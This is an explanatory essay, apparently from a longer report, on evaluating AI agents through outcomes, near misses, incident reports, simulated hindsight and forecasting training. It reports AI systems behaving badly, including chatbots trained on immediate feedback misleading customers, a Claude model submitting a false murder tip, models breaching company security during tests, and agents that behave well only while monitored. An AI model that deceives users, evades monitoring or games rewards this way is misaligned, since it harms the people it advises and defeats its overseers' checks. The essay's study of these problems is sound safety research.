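Where possible, it is better to make the harm reversible. With a tested backup that the agent can't reach, recovering a deleted database takes a few hours of work, so the company can tolerate the event and learn from it. If the harm can't be made reversible, approval has to rest on other evidence, such as limits on what the agent can do and tests designed to provoke the failure.

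### A model that behaves well until something changes

More monitored outcomes don't help detect an agent that behaves well only while it is monitored. Suppose a company thinks there is a 2 percent chance that its agent would misuse its access if it were ever unmonitored, and the agent then takes 10 million monitored actions without a problem. An agent that failed at random once in a million actions would almost never produce this record. But a trustworthy agent and one that waits for the monitoring to stop would both be certain to produce it, so the company should still put the chance of misuse at 2 percent.

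The rule of three covers only the conditions in which the company collected the record, so it doesn't help here. This limit matters even if the model isn't deceptive. Mythos 5's behavior in the UK exercise depended on internet access and missing safeguards, so someone who had watched it only in a closed environment would have had no similar outcomes to count.

Developers nevertheless rely on clean records. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging work or escaping control, and put the probability of a catastrophe at "very low but not negligible". According to SOFX, a news site, much of this confidence came from the model's similarity to earlier models that many people had used without signs of intentional misbehavior.

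That is reasonable evidence about situations the earlier models often met, but weak evidence about a model with new abilities or wider access. The available record can also omit incidents that nobody has discovered yet. The January hacking incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 itself, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, so nobody could have weighed it in February. The incident doesn't refute the report, since the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation.

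To learn more, a company has to change the conditions on purpose, for example by giving the agent fake credentials or an apparent gap in the monitoring. Each test provides more information about this risk than another million ordinary actions. The main weakness of these tests is that a capable model may detect them.

### Near misses

If disasters are too rare to count, a company can count near misses, the events that nearly led to one. The false murder tip was a near miss. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam label, rather than Anthropic's overseers, kept investigators from wasting time on it.

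Near misses are most useful when the company breaks the path to harm into steps. Suppose an agent writes a false report in one run in 1,000, a filter misses one false report in 100, and the staff who read what gets through believe one in 100. If the steps are independent, the chance of harm per run is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = one in ten million.

Showing this directly would take 30 million runs without a failure. Testing the steps separately takes about 10,000 runs of the agent and 1,000 trials each of the filter and the staff, which should produce around ten failures at each step. This gives a rough estimate within weeks.

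The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the filter and the staff make mistakes independently. A report convincing enough to get past the filter may also fool the staff. If the staff believed every report that the filter missed, the true risk would be one in 100,000, a hundred times the estimate. The company should therefore test the staff on reports that have passed the filter. Near misses are also surrogate outcomes, so a change that reduces them doesn't necessarily reduce disasters.

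### Incident reports

Incidents at other companies also provide outcomes if those companies report them, but some are slow to do so. Bot Mutiny notes that Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May 2026, and that Google did not disclose this until *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will require them to report within 72 hours. But these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to detect one. California's definition also focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would probably exclude a false tip marked as spam. Reporting many useful near misses will therefore remain voluntary.

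Public logs collect incidents that have been disclosed, so they can be incomplete. An entry in the OECD's log, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), lists three affected organizations and dates the incidents to between April and July. Eight days after the entry's date, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Such logs also rarely show how many times a model acted without an incident, so readers usually can't calculate an incident rate from them. A rise in reports may mean more failures, more use or better detection. The reports are more useful for finding kinds of failure that a company hadn't considered. The company can then write claims about those failures and test for them.

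### Scoring a forecast that can't resolve

A company can't wait for the outcome of a claim such as "this kind of agent will cause a catastrophe by 2100", but it can compare forecasters with one another. In reciprocal scoring, two groups forecast separately, and the organizers score each person by how close they come to the other group's median. Forecasters can't see the other group's work, so if they expect its members to think carefully, their best strategy is to think carefully too.

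In a self-resolving market, each forecaster in turn sees the earlier forecasts and adds a new one, after which the market has a small chance of closing. When it closes, the organizers treat the final forecast as if it were the outcome and use it to score most of the earlier ones. The last forecaster has seen the most information, so in theory everyone does best by being honest, provided they expect the others to be honest too.

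Both methods give people a reason to make an effort, but they reward agreement rather than accuracy. In the existential risk tournament, the experts' forecast for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was 8.6 percent. Suppose one forecaster had said 60 percent and another 5 percent. If reciprocal scoring penalized squared distance from the experts' forecast, the first would get a penalty of 0.264 and the second 0.001, which strongly favors the second. AI then won gold, so the first forecaster would have had the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.90.

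The forecast that scores best also depends on the group it is scored against. For human extinction by 2100, it would be 1 percent against the superforecasters and 6 percent against the experts. If two groups of copies of one AI model were scored against each other, they would probably score well for mistakes they shared.

A company can test such a method on claims that resolve. It can score its reviewers against one another on forecasts of outages over the next 90 days, then check whether those with the best reciprocal scores also have the best Brier scores once the outcomes are known. If they don't, the company has no reason to trust the method on claims about 2100. A match would show only that the method works for outages, a subject on which the reviewers have had plenty of feedback.

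## Simulating outcomes instead of waiting for them

A company that can't wait for a real outcome can show its raters a simulated one. Suppose a chatbot recommends a laptop. Within seconds, a second model can play the customer, decide whether to buy, and generate what happens when the laptop arrives. The rater then judges the advice after seeing this simulated result. In January 2025, researchers at Princeton University proposed training chatbots on such ratings and named the method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. They published the final version of their paper, *RLHS*, in July 2026. Unlike OpenAI's deployment simulation, which forecasts only what a model will write, the method simulates the consequences of an answer.

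### How immediate feedback can reward misleading answers

Someone who rates advice before anyone has acted on it must predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. The chatbot can therefore raise its score by giving better advice or by making the customer more optimistic. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should offer a mode optimized for long-term well-being, and points out that the answer people want to hear about a relationship or a hard decision is often not the best one for them.

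*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, was an early report of this problem. In their experiments, RLHF made models better at convincing people but not at answering reading questions or writing programs. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code for those experiments. In the reading task, the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all. Under those conditions a model can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll restored the stories and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and they no longer saw reward hacking.

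The critics repeated only one of the experiments and left out the tests with people. They still accept that training on feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on their users' ratings. But the 2024 results are weak evidence about how often it happens in ordinary training with paid annotators.

The shopping experiments behind RLHS show the effect more clearly, though in an artificial setting. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, reports how often a chatbot told customers that the cheapest of three products had the feature they needed. When the chatbot's own product information showed that the feature was missing, Llama-3-8b made this claim in 11.8 percent of cases before training on immediate feedback and in 67.9 percent afterward. When the information didn't mention the feature, the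 figure rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent.

The researchers also gave the model multiple-choice questions about the same products and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. The results suggest that the training left the model's knowledge of the products largely intact but weakened the connection between that knowledge and what it told customers. This is encouraging for RLHS, because a model that still has the right information could use it to simulate outcomes.

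### Foresight value and hindsight value

*RLHS* defines two ways to value an answer. Let s be the state of the world, such as whether a television has the resolution a customer needs, and let U be the benefit the customer ends up with. The world model is the AI system that simulates outcomes.

Foresight value = E[U], with s drawn from the rater's beliefs after the conversation

Hindsight value = E[U], with s drawn from the world model's predictions

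Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution and plans to buy the cheapest television in the store. U is 1 if the television has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. Before the conversation, the customer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it has 8K, so the foresight value of buying it is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The chatbot then falsely says that it does, which makes the customer 95 percent sure and raises the foresight value to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The world model has the product's specifications and estimates the chance at 2 percent, so the hindsight value is 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 whatever the chatbot said. The false statement therefore benefits a chatbot that learns from foresight values but not one that learns from hindsight values.

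The false statement can still affect what the customer buys, and it should, because advice does good or harm through the decisions people make. But it must not affect the predicted result of the purchase, so the developer has to keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt when generating that prediction. Otherwise, the world model could copy the claim that the television has 8K into the simulated outcome, and the chatbot would still benefit from the false statement.

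### One shopping trip, from question to training

In the main experiment, a customer chooses among three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees a table of these features, but the customer has to ask about them. Suppose the products are televisions. Option A costs $1,860 and has 8K resolution, option B costs $1,010 and has 4K, and option C costs $1,438 and has 8K.

The customer asks which televisions have 8K and which of those is cheapest. The chatbot recommends B. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model that plays the customer, reasons about the conversation and decides to buy B. With immediate feedback, the simulated customer rates the chatbot at this point and is delighted with the bargain. With hindsight simulation, the customer learns that the new television has only 4K before rating the chatbot.

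To give the rating, the simulated customer also talks to a second store's chatbot, then says which store gave the more satisfactory service. If the second chatbot recommended option C, the customer may prefer the first store before the televisions arrive and the second afterward.

The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons and used them for training in two ways. One was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which follows the usual RLHF steps with a reward model and adds a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's original behavior. The reward model scores new answers without a new simulation, so it must already have learned from the comparisons which kinds of answer turn out well.

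Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. It adjusts the chatbot to minimize

−ln σ(β[ln(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − ln(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))]),

where y₁ is the answer the customer preferred and y₂ is the other one. Here π is the chatbot's current probability of giving an answer, π₀ is its probability before training, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and β controls how far the chatbot may move from its starting point. The expression gets smaller as y₁ becomes more likely, relative to where it started, and y₂ less likely.

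The researchers measured the result by the customer's true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. In the example, buying B gives −1, buying C gives 1, and buying A gives 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77.

Most of the experiments used partial hindsight, in which the customer learns only about the product they bought. With oracle hindsight, they learn about all three products. In one of the paper's failure cases, the customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the expensive one. The customer bought it and was content, with a true utility of 770 / 950 = 0.81. With partial hindsight, the customer would never learn about the cheaper dishwasher. Similarly,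 a record of allowed actions doesn't show what a blocked action would have done.

### How far ahead the simulation has to look

A television disappoints its buyer as soon as it arrives, but a career change takes years to pay off. *RLHS* includes a formula for how much a rater can miss when the simulation stops early. Let r be the benefit at each step, between r_min and r_max, and let each later step count for γ times as much as the one before. If the simulation stops after N steps, the estimated difference in value between two chatbots is off by at most

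γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and benefits between −1 and 1 (a range of 2), the largest possible error is 0.9²¹ × 2 / 0.1 = 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50.

These errors affect how often a rater picks the better chatbot. Suppose the better chatbot's true advantage is one point and the rater chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. A rater who saw the whole future would then choose it 73 percent of the time. After 20 steps, the figure could be anywhere from 23 to 96 percent. After 50 steps, it must be between 71 and 75 percent.

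The result depends heavily on γ. If γ is 0.99, which gives the distant future more weight, the error after 50 steps could still be as large as 120, and reducing it to 0.09 would take about 760 steps. The formula also covers only the error from stopping early and assumes that the simulated steps are right. In practice, a world model would have far more chances to go wrong when simulating 760 steps than when simulating one delivery.

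### What happened in the experiments

The researchers trained a chatbot based on Llama-2-7b with PPO on immediate feedback. Its simulated customers gave it an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average true utility was −0.71. Utility is negative only when a customer buys a product without the required feature, so at least 71 percent of the customers must have done so.

With partial hindsight simulated by Llama-3.1-70B, true utility was +0.18, a large improvement but only modestly better than if every customer had bought nothing. When Llama-2-7b simulated the outcomes itself, true utility was +0.12. Immediate feedback did somewhat less damage with DPO (−0.51) than with PPO, perhaps because PPO gives the chatbot more chances to find new answers that exploit the reward model.

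The researchers found the same pattern when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses. They also gave the shopping chatbots general tests of truthfulness, without further training. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize fabricated answers, Llama-3-8b scored 57 percent originally, 50 percent after training on immediate feedback, and 58 percent after training with hindsight. Training with hindsight therefore mostly avoided a loss on this test, though it brought larger gains on some others.

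To test whether the results held for people, the researchers randomly assigned 200 participants to one of two Llama-3-8b chatbots they had trained with DPO. Participants questioned the chatbot about a product, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, gave a second rating, and chose to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
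|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, but their ratings diverged once they learned what they had bought. A company that collected only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot.

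The differences after the result are large and unlikely to be due to chance. But the study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance. All ten people who used the same chatbot in a scenario chose from the same few replies, so the evidence is weaker than 200 independent conversations would provide. Participants also didn't spend their own money, and the session took about five minutes.

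All the training feedback, immediate and simulated, came from Llama-3.1-70B rather than from people. To justify this, the researchers compared the model's choice of store with the majority choice of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and the two matched every time. Ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74 percent, and a majority vote does not show how much the 30 people disagreed.

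The chatbots also ran on small models from 2023 and 2024. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment on models like those of late 2026. A stronger model could simulate outcomes better, but it might also find ways of influencing a rater that a small model would miss.

### Can a model simulate its own outcomes?

The most surprising claim in *RLHS* is that the chatbot's own world model can simulate the outcomes. The paper argues that errors in the world model don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort the outcomes. The +0.12 result supports this argument, because Llama-2-7b improved even though it simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger model did.

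The argument is sound as far as it goes. A simulation can give the rater information that the model had and the rater lacked, so the model no longer gains by hiding it. In the shopping tasks, the developers had already written that information in the table of product features. The customer learned it from the simulated delivery, but the developers learned nothing new about televisions.

Most advice comes without such a table. Suppose a chatbot can recommend that the warehouse worker train as an electrician or take an online programming course. Of similar workers, 55 percent actually find skilled work after the electrician's course and 30 percent after the programming course. But the world model learned mostly from text written when programmers were in short supply, and its estimates are 50 and 70 percent. A rater who sees 100 simulated futures for each course will prefer the programming course,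 and training will make the chatbot recommend it more often. The rater will have approved bad advice even though nobody misled them. Simulating 10,000 futures would only give a more precise measurement of the world model's 50 and 70 percent.

A chatbot that draws on the same text may recommend the programming course from the start. The simulation will then support the advice, and the rater may take this as confirmation even though both come from the same mistake. As with graders, a world model from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes.

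Training can also make such errors worse. If the world model slightly overrates some courses and slightly underrates others, the chatbot will tend to settle on the most overrated ones, because PPO adjusts it toward whatever scores well. The chatbot can learn to exploit these existing errors even though it can't introduce new ones through persuasion.

A related method from October 2026 has the same limit. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to predict a user's reply to its draft and revise the draft before showing it. This raised accuracy from 74.1 to 79.6 percent on hard mathematics problems that the assistant worked through with a simulated user. But Zeng and colleagues warn that if only the user has the missing information, predicting the reply is guesswork, and the assistant should ask a question instead. An outcome simulator asked whether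 a laptop will run a program should similarly be able to report that the answer is unknown, so that a guess isn't mistaken for a result.

### Simulated customers who are too easy to please

Hindsight simulation also depends on a model to simulate what the customer buys and how they feel about it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The AI agent succeeded on 63.6 percent of the tasks with real customers and as many as 77.8 percent with simulated ones.

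The simulated customers made the job easier than real people did. They volunteered details such as order numbers, and when something went wrong they tended to politely try another approach instead of complaining. OpenAI's GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages as a customer, compared with 15 percent for people. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behavior, task outcomes and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When the researchers gave GPT-5 Mini a prompt based on these findings, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

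Simulators also gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the agent were higher by 18 percent of the scale. RLHS partly avoids this problem because the simulated customer picks the better of two stores, so overrating both equally doesn't change the choice. The bias still matters if the simulated customer penalizes one kind of failure less than another. For example, if it barely penalizes late delivery, the chatbot will learn to recommend stores that deliver late.

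A simulator may also be too hard to mislead. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that language models playing students with a particular misconception tended to drop it and solve the problem again after any feedback, whether or not the feedback addressed the mistake. In the shopping tasks, the simulated customer can't see the table, so a false statement about a television can still mislead them. But a model playing a taxpayer may know the law and ignore a chatbot's mistake that would cost a real person money. The simulated outcome would then look fine, and the rater would approve the bad advice.

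Such differences affect the assistants that developers train. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants on writing tasks. When an ordinary language model played the user, the assistant's score with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6 percent of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers first trained the simulator on messages from real users, people preferred the resulting assistant 58.1 percent of the time. On a separate test, a larger simulator helped only if it had been trained on real messages.

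These ratings are immediate, because participants chose between drafts as they went along. Suh and colleagues show that a realistic partner improves the conversation, but they don't show that it would correctly predict what a person does a month later. Their simulator trained on real messages could be poor at predicting whether someone finishes an electrician's course.

Researchers are making simulated users more realistic. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) observed that simulators fill gaps in a user's description with assumptions and drift toward a generic person. They had a model describe a real user, simulated a conversation from the description, compared it with the real one and revised the description. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average resemblance rose from 3.41 to 4.93 after one revision and to 6.10 after ten. The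 same AI model that played the user gave these scores. The comparison covers only the conversation, so it doesn't test what the simulated person would do afterward.

A simulator that resembles users on average can still misrepresent some of them badly. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) describes earlier findings that tests with simulated users estimate an agent's performance poorly and obscure disparities between demographic groups. For example, if a simulator represents confident customers well and hesitant ones badly, a chatbot can improve in the simulation while getting worse for the hesitant customers, who are the most likely to follow bad advice.

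### When the simulation stops at the sale

A simulator can predict people's choices quite well and still reward misleading answers if the simulation ends too early. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for simulated audiences. For each product, the model wrote two pitches, 20 simulated customers with different personalities chose between them, and training made the winning pitch more likely.

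Simulated customers preferred the trained Llama-3.1-8B model's pitches to the original model's about 56 percent of the time. Real people chose them in 520 of 925 comparisons, also 56 percent, so the simulation predicted the average gain with people very well. But the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. The effect on social media posts was less consistent. Disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts by Qwen3-8B and fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent of posts by Llama.

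None of these simulated customers received the product. Their choice was an outcome of the pitch, but it still relied on foresight because they had to predict what the product would be like. For hindsight to discourage misleading pitches, the simulation has to continue until the customer can find out whether the pitch was accurate. That happens at delivery for a television, but may not happen until retirement for a savings plan.

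### Checking the simulator against real outcomes

A simulated outcome is a forecast, so a company can score it like any other. Suppose a store's world model simulates each laptop purchase 100 times. If the laptop runs the customer's program in 90 of the simulations, the store records a forecast of 90 percent before the laptop ships. Two weeks later, the store asks a random sample of buyers whether their programs run, and computes the world model's Brier score and skill score. A real follow-up, such as the UK trial of GPT-4o's advice, could test forecasts about advice in the same way.

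The sample should include customers who ignored the advice as well as those who followed it, because RLHS also depends on predicting what customers will do. If the world model predicts that 80 percent of customers will buy the recommended laptop and only 40 percent do, many of the purchases it simulates would never have happened.

The store also needs to compare the errors across products. A world model whose predictions are 5 points too optimistic for every laptop will usually still rank the laptops correctly. But if its predictions are right on average and 30 points too optimistic for one brand, the chatbot will learn to recommend that brand.

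Finally, the store has to repeat the check after training. Suh and colleagues note that a simulator must stay realistic as the assistant's behavior changes. If the chatbot used to recommend the suspect brand to one customer in 50 and now recommends it to half, the original sample contained hardly any of the purchases that now matter most.

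## Training models on outcomes

A store that scores its world model against real purchases can also use those purchases to improve the model. Similarly, a company can use real outages to train a code reviewer such as Copilot to forecast them better. The company can also train the model that writes the code to make changes that last. Training the reviewer first is safer, because bad training data would then lead to wrong forecasts rather than to a coding model merging bad code.

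### Learning to forecast from old news

Most of the research on training a judge this way has used news events. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on past events. For each example, they picked a past date, collected news articles published up to then, and generated a yes-or-no question about what would happen next. The model read only those articles, reasoned in writing and gave a probability. A separate resolver, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read later news and decided whether the event had happened. The resolver never saw the forecasts, and the training didn't change it.

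The reward was the log score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. The model made four attempts at each question, and training compared each attempt's reward with the average of the four. Suppose the forecasts are 20, 40, 60 and 90 percent, and the event happens. The average reward is −0.79. The 90 percent forecast scores 0.68 above the average, so the reasoning that led to it becomes more likely. The 20 percent forecast scores 0.82 below, so the reasoning that led to it becomes less likely. If the event doesn't happen, the 90 percent forecast scores 1.31 below the average for that outcome. Comparing attempts at the same question keeps the model from being penalized for an event that nobody could have foreseen.

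The researchers used 5,120 questions for training, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested the model on later questions, including 293 that people had written for Metaculus. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| The same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
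| Qwen3-235B, about seven times as large | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, without squaring.

The improvement is large, but the untrained model's Brier score was hardly better than the 0.25 that someone would get by saying 50 percent every time. Better calibration probably explains about half the gain. Squaring the two calibration errors gives roughly 0.047 and 0.011, a difference of 0.036 out of a total improvement of 0.068. A company could get much of that half more easily by fitting a formula that corrects the untrained model's overconfidence. The other half seems to be a real improvement in predicting which events will happen.

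Turtel and colleagues work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training data, so they have an interest in the result. They have published the questions and the trained model, which lets others check the result.

### How the training can go wrong

Some of the same researchers had more trouble a year earlier, when they trained a smaller model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and later added 100,000 generated ones (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*). They used the Brier score as the reward. With the standard training method, the model became very overconfident, and 39.3 percent of its forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, many of them exactly 0 or 1.

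The cause they suggest is a small step in the standard method, which divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of rewards for that question. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance of happening, and the model makes two attempts, one saying 90 percent and the other 99 percent. If the event happens, the bolder forecast beats the average of the two by 0.005. If it doesn't, the bolder forecast falls short by 0.085. On average, the bolder forecast loses:

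0.9 × 0.005 − 0.1 × 0.085 = −0.004.

Dividing by the spread turns both differences into exactly 1, and now the bolder forecast wins:

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8.

A proper scoring rule therefore doesn't guarantee honest forecasts if a later step changes the rewards. When the researchers removed the division, only 7.9 percent of forecasts were extreme, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. They added penalties for both problems. They also showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it started to memorize the outcomes.

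The best version, which combined seven forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 test questions, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151. Training closed about 40 percent of the gap between the original model and the market.

### Waiting for the real outcome

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to forecast events that haven't happened yet. The system collects about 2,000 candidate questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500. At eight in the evening, the model searches the web and forecasts what will happen by the next day. The system stores the model's searches, reasoning and probability. The following evening, it looks up the results, fills in the rewards and trains the model on the stored attempts.

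Han and colleagues trained three small models for eight days. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved, and the models also got better at multiple-choice and numerical questions, which the training hadn't included.

Although the wait was only a day, the system couldn't find a result on time for 35.65 percent of the questions and discarded them. Some of these questions were about events that had been postponed or canceled. If such questions are more likely to be discarded, the training data overstates how often events happen on schedule, which is another form of selective labels.

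A longer wait would also make the stored attempts stale. The model changes little in one day, but after 90 days of daily training, the reward for an old attempt would apply to reasoning that the model might no longer produce. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

### When the future leaks into the test

A great advantage of waiting for events to happen is that nobody can look up the answer beforehand. A backtest, which asks a model to forecast past events, can go wrong in several ways.

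The model's original training data may have included reports of the event. Turtel and colleagues say all their training events resolved after Qwen3-32B's knowledge cutoff. But Alibaba released that model in April 2025, after the first forecast dates in the test, so the claim depends on knowing the exact cutoff. The model would have had the same knowledge before it was trained on outcomes, but that training could have taught it to use the knowledge.

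Articles can also carry the wrong date, or include a paragraph that an editor added later. For their 2025 test, Turtel and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to look for news that nobody could have known at the time, and dropped the questions where it found any.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers too. Suppose someone asked in 2024 whether each of 100 companies would go bankrupt by 2030, and ten had done so by 2025. A researcher who collects only resolved questions in 2025 gets those ten, all with the answer yes. The 2025 test avoided this by including only questions whose original closing date had passed when the researchers collected them.

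A company that trains a reviewer on its own records faces the same danger. The page for an old code change may now link to the edit that reverted it, or carry a comment from the engineer who fixed the outage. A reviewer trained on this page will learn to look for such clues. The right training data is the time-stamped record of what the original reviewer saw.

FutureWorld's models can't look up outcomes that haven't happened yet, but they can find prediction markets on the web. Polymarket's prices were far more accurate than any model in the 2025 test, so a model could do well by copying them. That would teach it little that is useful for reviewing code, because nobody runs a market on whether a particular code change will fail.

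### How good AI forecasters are now

In the summer of 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots forecast the same questions for Metaculus. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in the spring of 2026, when 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. The p-value for the summer difference was 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. Either team could be slightly better, but the professionals no longer have the large lead they had a year earlier.

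The best individual human forecasters still outperform the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer round. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion using a separate set of questions.

Bots have also started to win open forecasting contests. In 2025, Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. By August 2026, bots held first, fourth and fifth place in the Summer Metaculus Cup, according to his *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). AI systems finished first and second in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

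These contests don't show how much of the progress came from training on outcomes, because the bots differ in their underlying models, their searches and the way they combine forecasts.

### Would a good news forecaster make a good overseer?

Skill learned on one kind of news question carries over to others. Turtel and colleagues trained on generated questions and saw gains on human-written ones. But none of these experiments asked a forecaster to judge what an AI system had done.

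The skill may not carry over completely. News events in these tests happen fairly often, while perhaps one approved change in 100 causes an outage, so a model trained on news might greatly overestimate the chance of an outage. The evidence also differs, because a reviewer reads code instead of articles. A coding model may also learn to write changes that look safer than they are, while news stories are seldom written to fool forecasters.

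A company could test whether training on outcomes improves a model's forecasts by comparing four copies of the model. It leaves the first copy untrained and trains the second on 5,000 news questions and their outcomes. It trains the third on the same questions with the outcomes shuffled at random, so that copy learns the answer format and the overall rate of events but not which events happen. It trains the fourth to predict the outcomes of 5,000 of the company's past approvals, using only what the reviewer knew at the time. All four copies then forecast whether each of 10,000 later changes will cause an outage within 90 days, as about 100 of them will.

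Before comparing the copies, the company should use a separate sample to adjust each copy's probabilities to the lower failure rate. Otherwise a copy could score best just by giving lower probabilities. If the copy trained on news then identifies the failing changes better than both the untrained copy and the one trained on shuffled outcomes, forecasting skill transfers. If only the copy trained on approvals does better, the company needs to train on its own records, which include only about 50 outages per 5,000 approvals. The company should repeat the test on changes in which another model has deliberately hidden a fault.

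### From short forecasts to long ones

The training questions in *Future-as-Label* resolved within days or weeks. In a long exchange, Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, discussed whether such training would help with outcomes that take years.

Christiano asked whether a system that predicts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes wouldn't also predict well over 1,000. Ngo replied that most long tasks are different tasks from their short versions. For example, he said, reducing reported crime over ten minutes has almost nothing to do with reducing it over ten years. But he allowed that prediction might be an exception, because it is such a natural concept. The two were fairly close on prediction, which is the point that matters for training a judge. Christiano expected a model trained on one-day forecasts to do badly at first on 100-day forecasts, and then to improve a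 great deal with moderate extra training.

They disagreed more about how much long-term data developers could use. Ngo separated measurements that are easy enough to collect for training from those that are slower and harder to collect, which show whether a system already in use is doing a good job. An AI system that never trained on the second kind would have had no chance to learn how to game it. Christiano expected the gap between the two to be smaller, and thought that collecting 10,000 historical examples of year-long plans was quite realistic. If training already covers time spans from a second to a month, a factor of more than two million, extending it to two years adds only another factor of 24.

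Christiano also pointed out a limit that more data wouldn't remove. A model that learns to predict outcomes a week away may also predict outcomes a year away, but still fail to generalize from what people can measure to what they care about. In the payment example, a reviewer could become excellent at forecasting which outages will appear in the incident log a year from now and learn nothing about outages that are never logged.

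### Rewarding an action now and correcting the reward later

The simplest way for developers to train the model that acts on late outcomes is to reward it immediately with their best guess, then keep revising the reward as they learn more. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, expects developers to do this by default. It keeps training fast, and the model also gets better at planning ahead.

Suppose a coding model writes a change on 1 September and gets a provisional reward of 0.8. In October the change causes an outage, and the company decides that the reward should have been 0.1. It can't take back the training it has already done, but it can train on the same change again with a reward of

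0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7.

In the simplest methods, the effect of training is proportional to the reward, so the two steps together have about the same effect as a single reward of 0.1. This works only if the model hasn't changed much since September.

The edits also depend on somebody noticing the failure. Imagine two styles of code that each fail in 10 percent of cases. One style crashes visibly, and the other loses a few payments without an error message. The company will lower the rewards for the first style and leave the second at 0.8, so the model will learn to write code in the second style.

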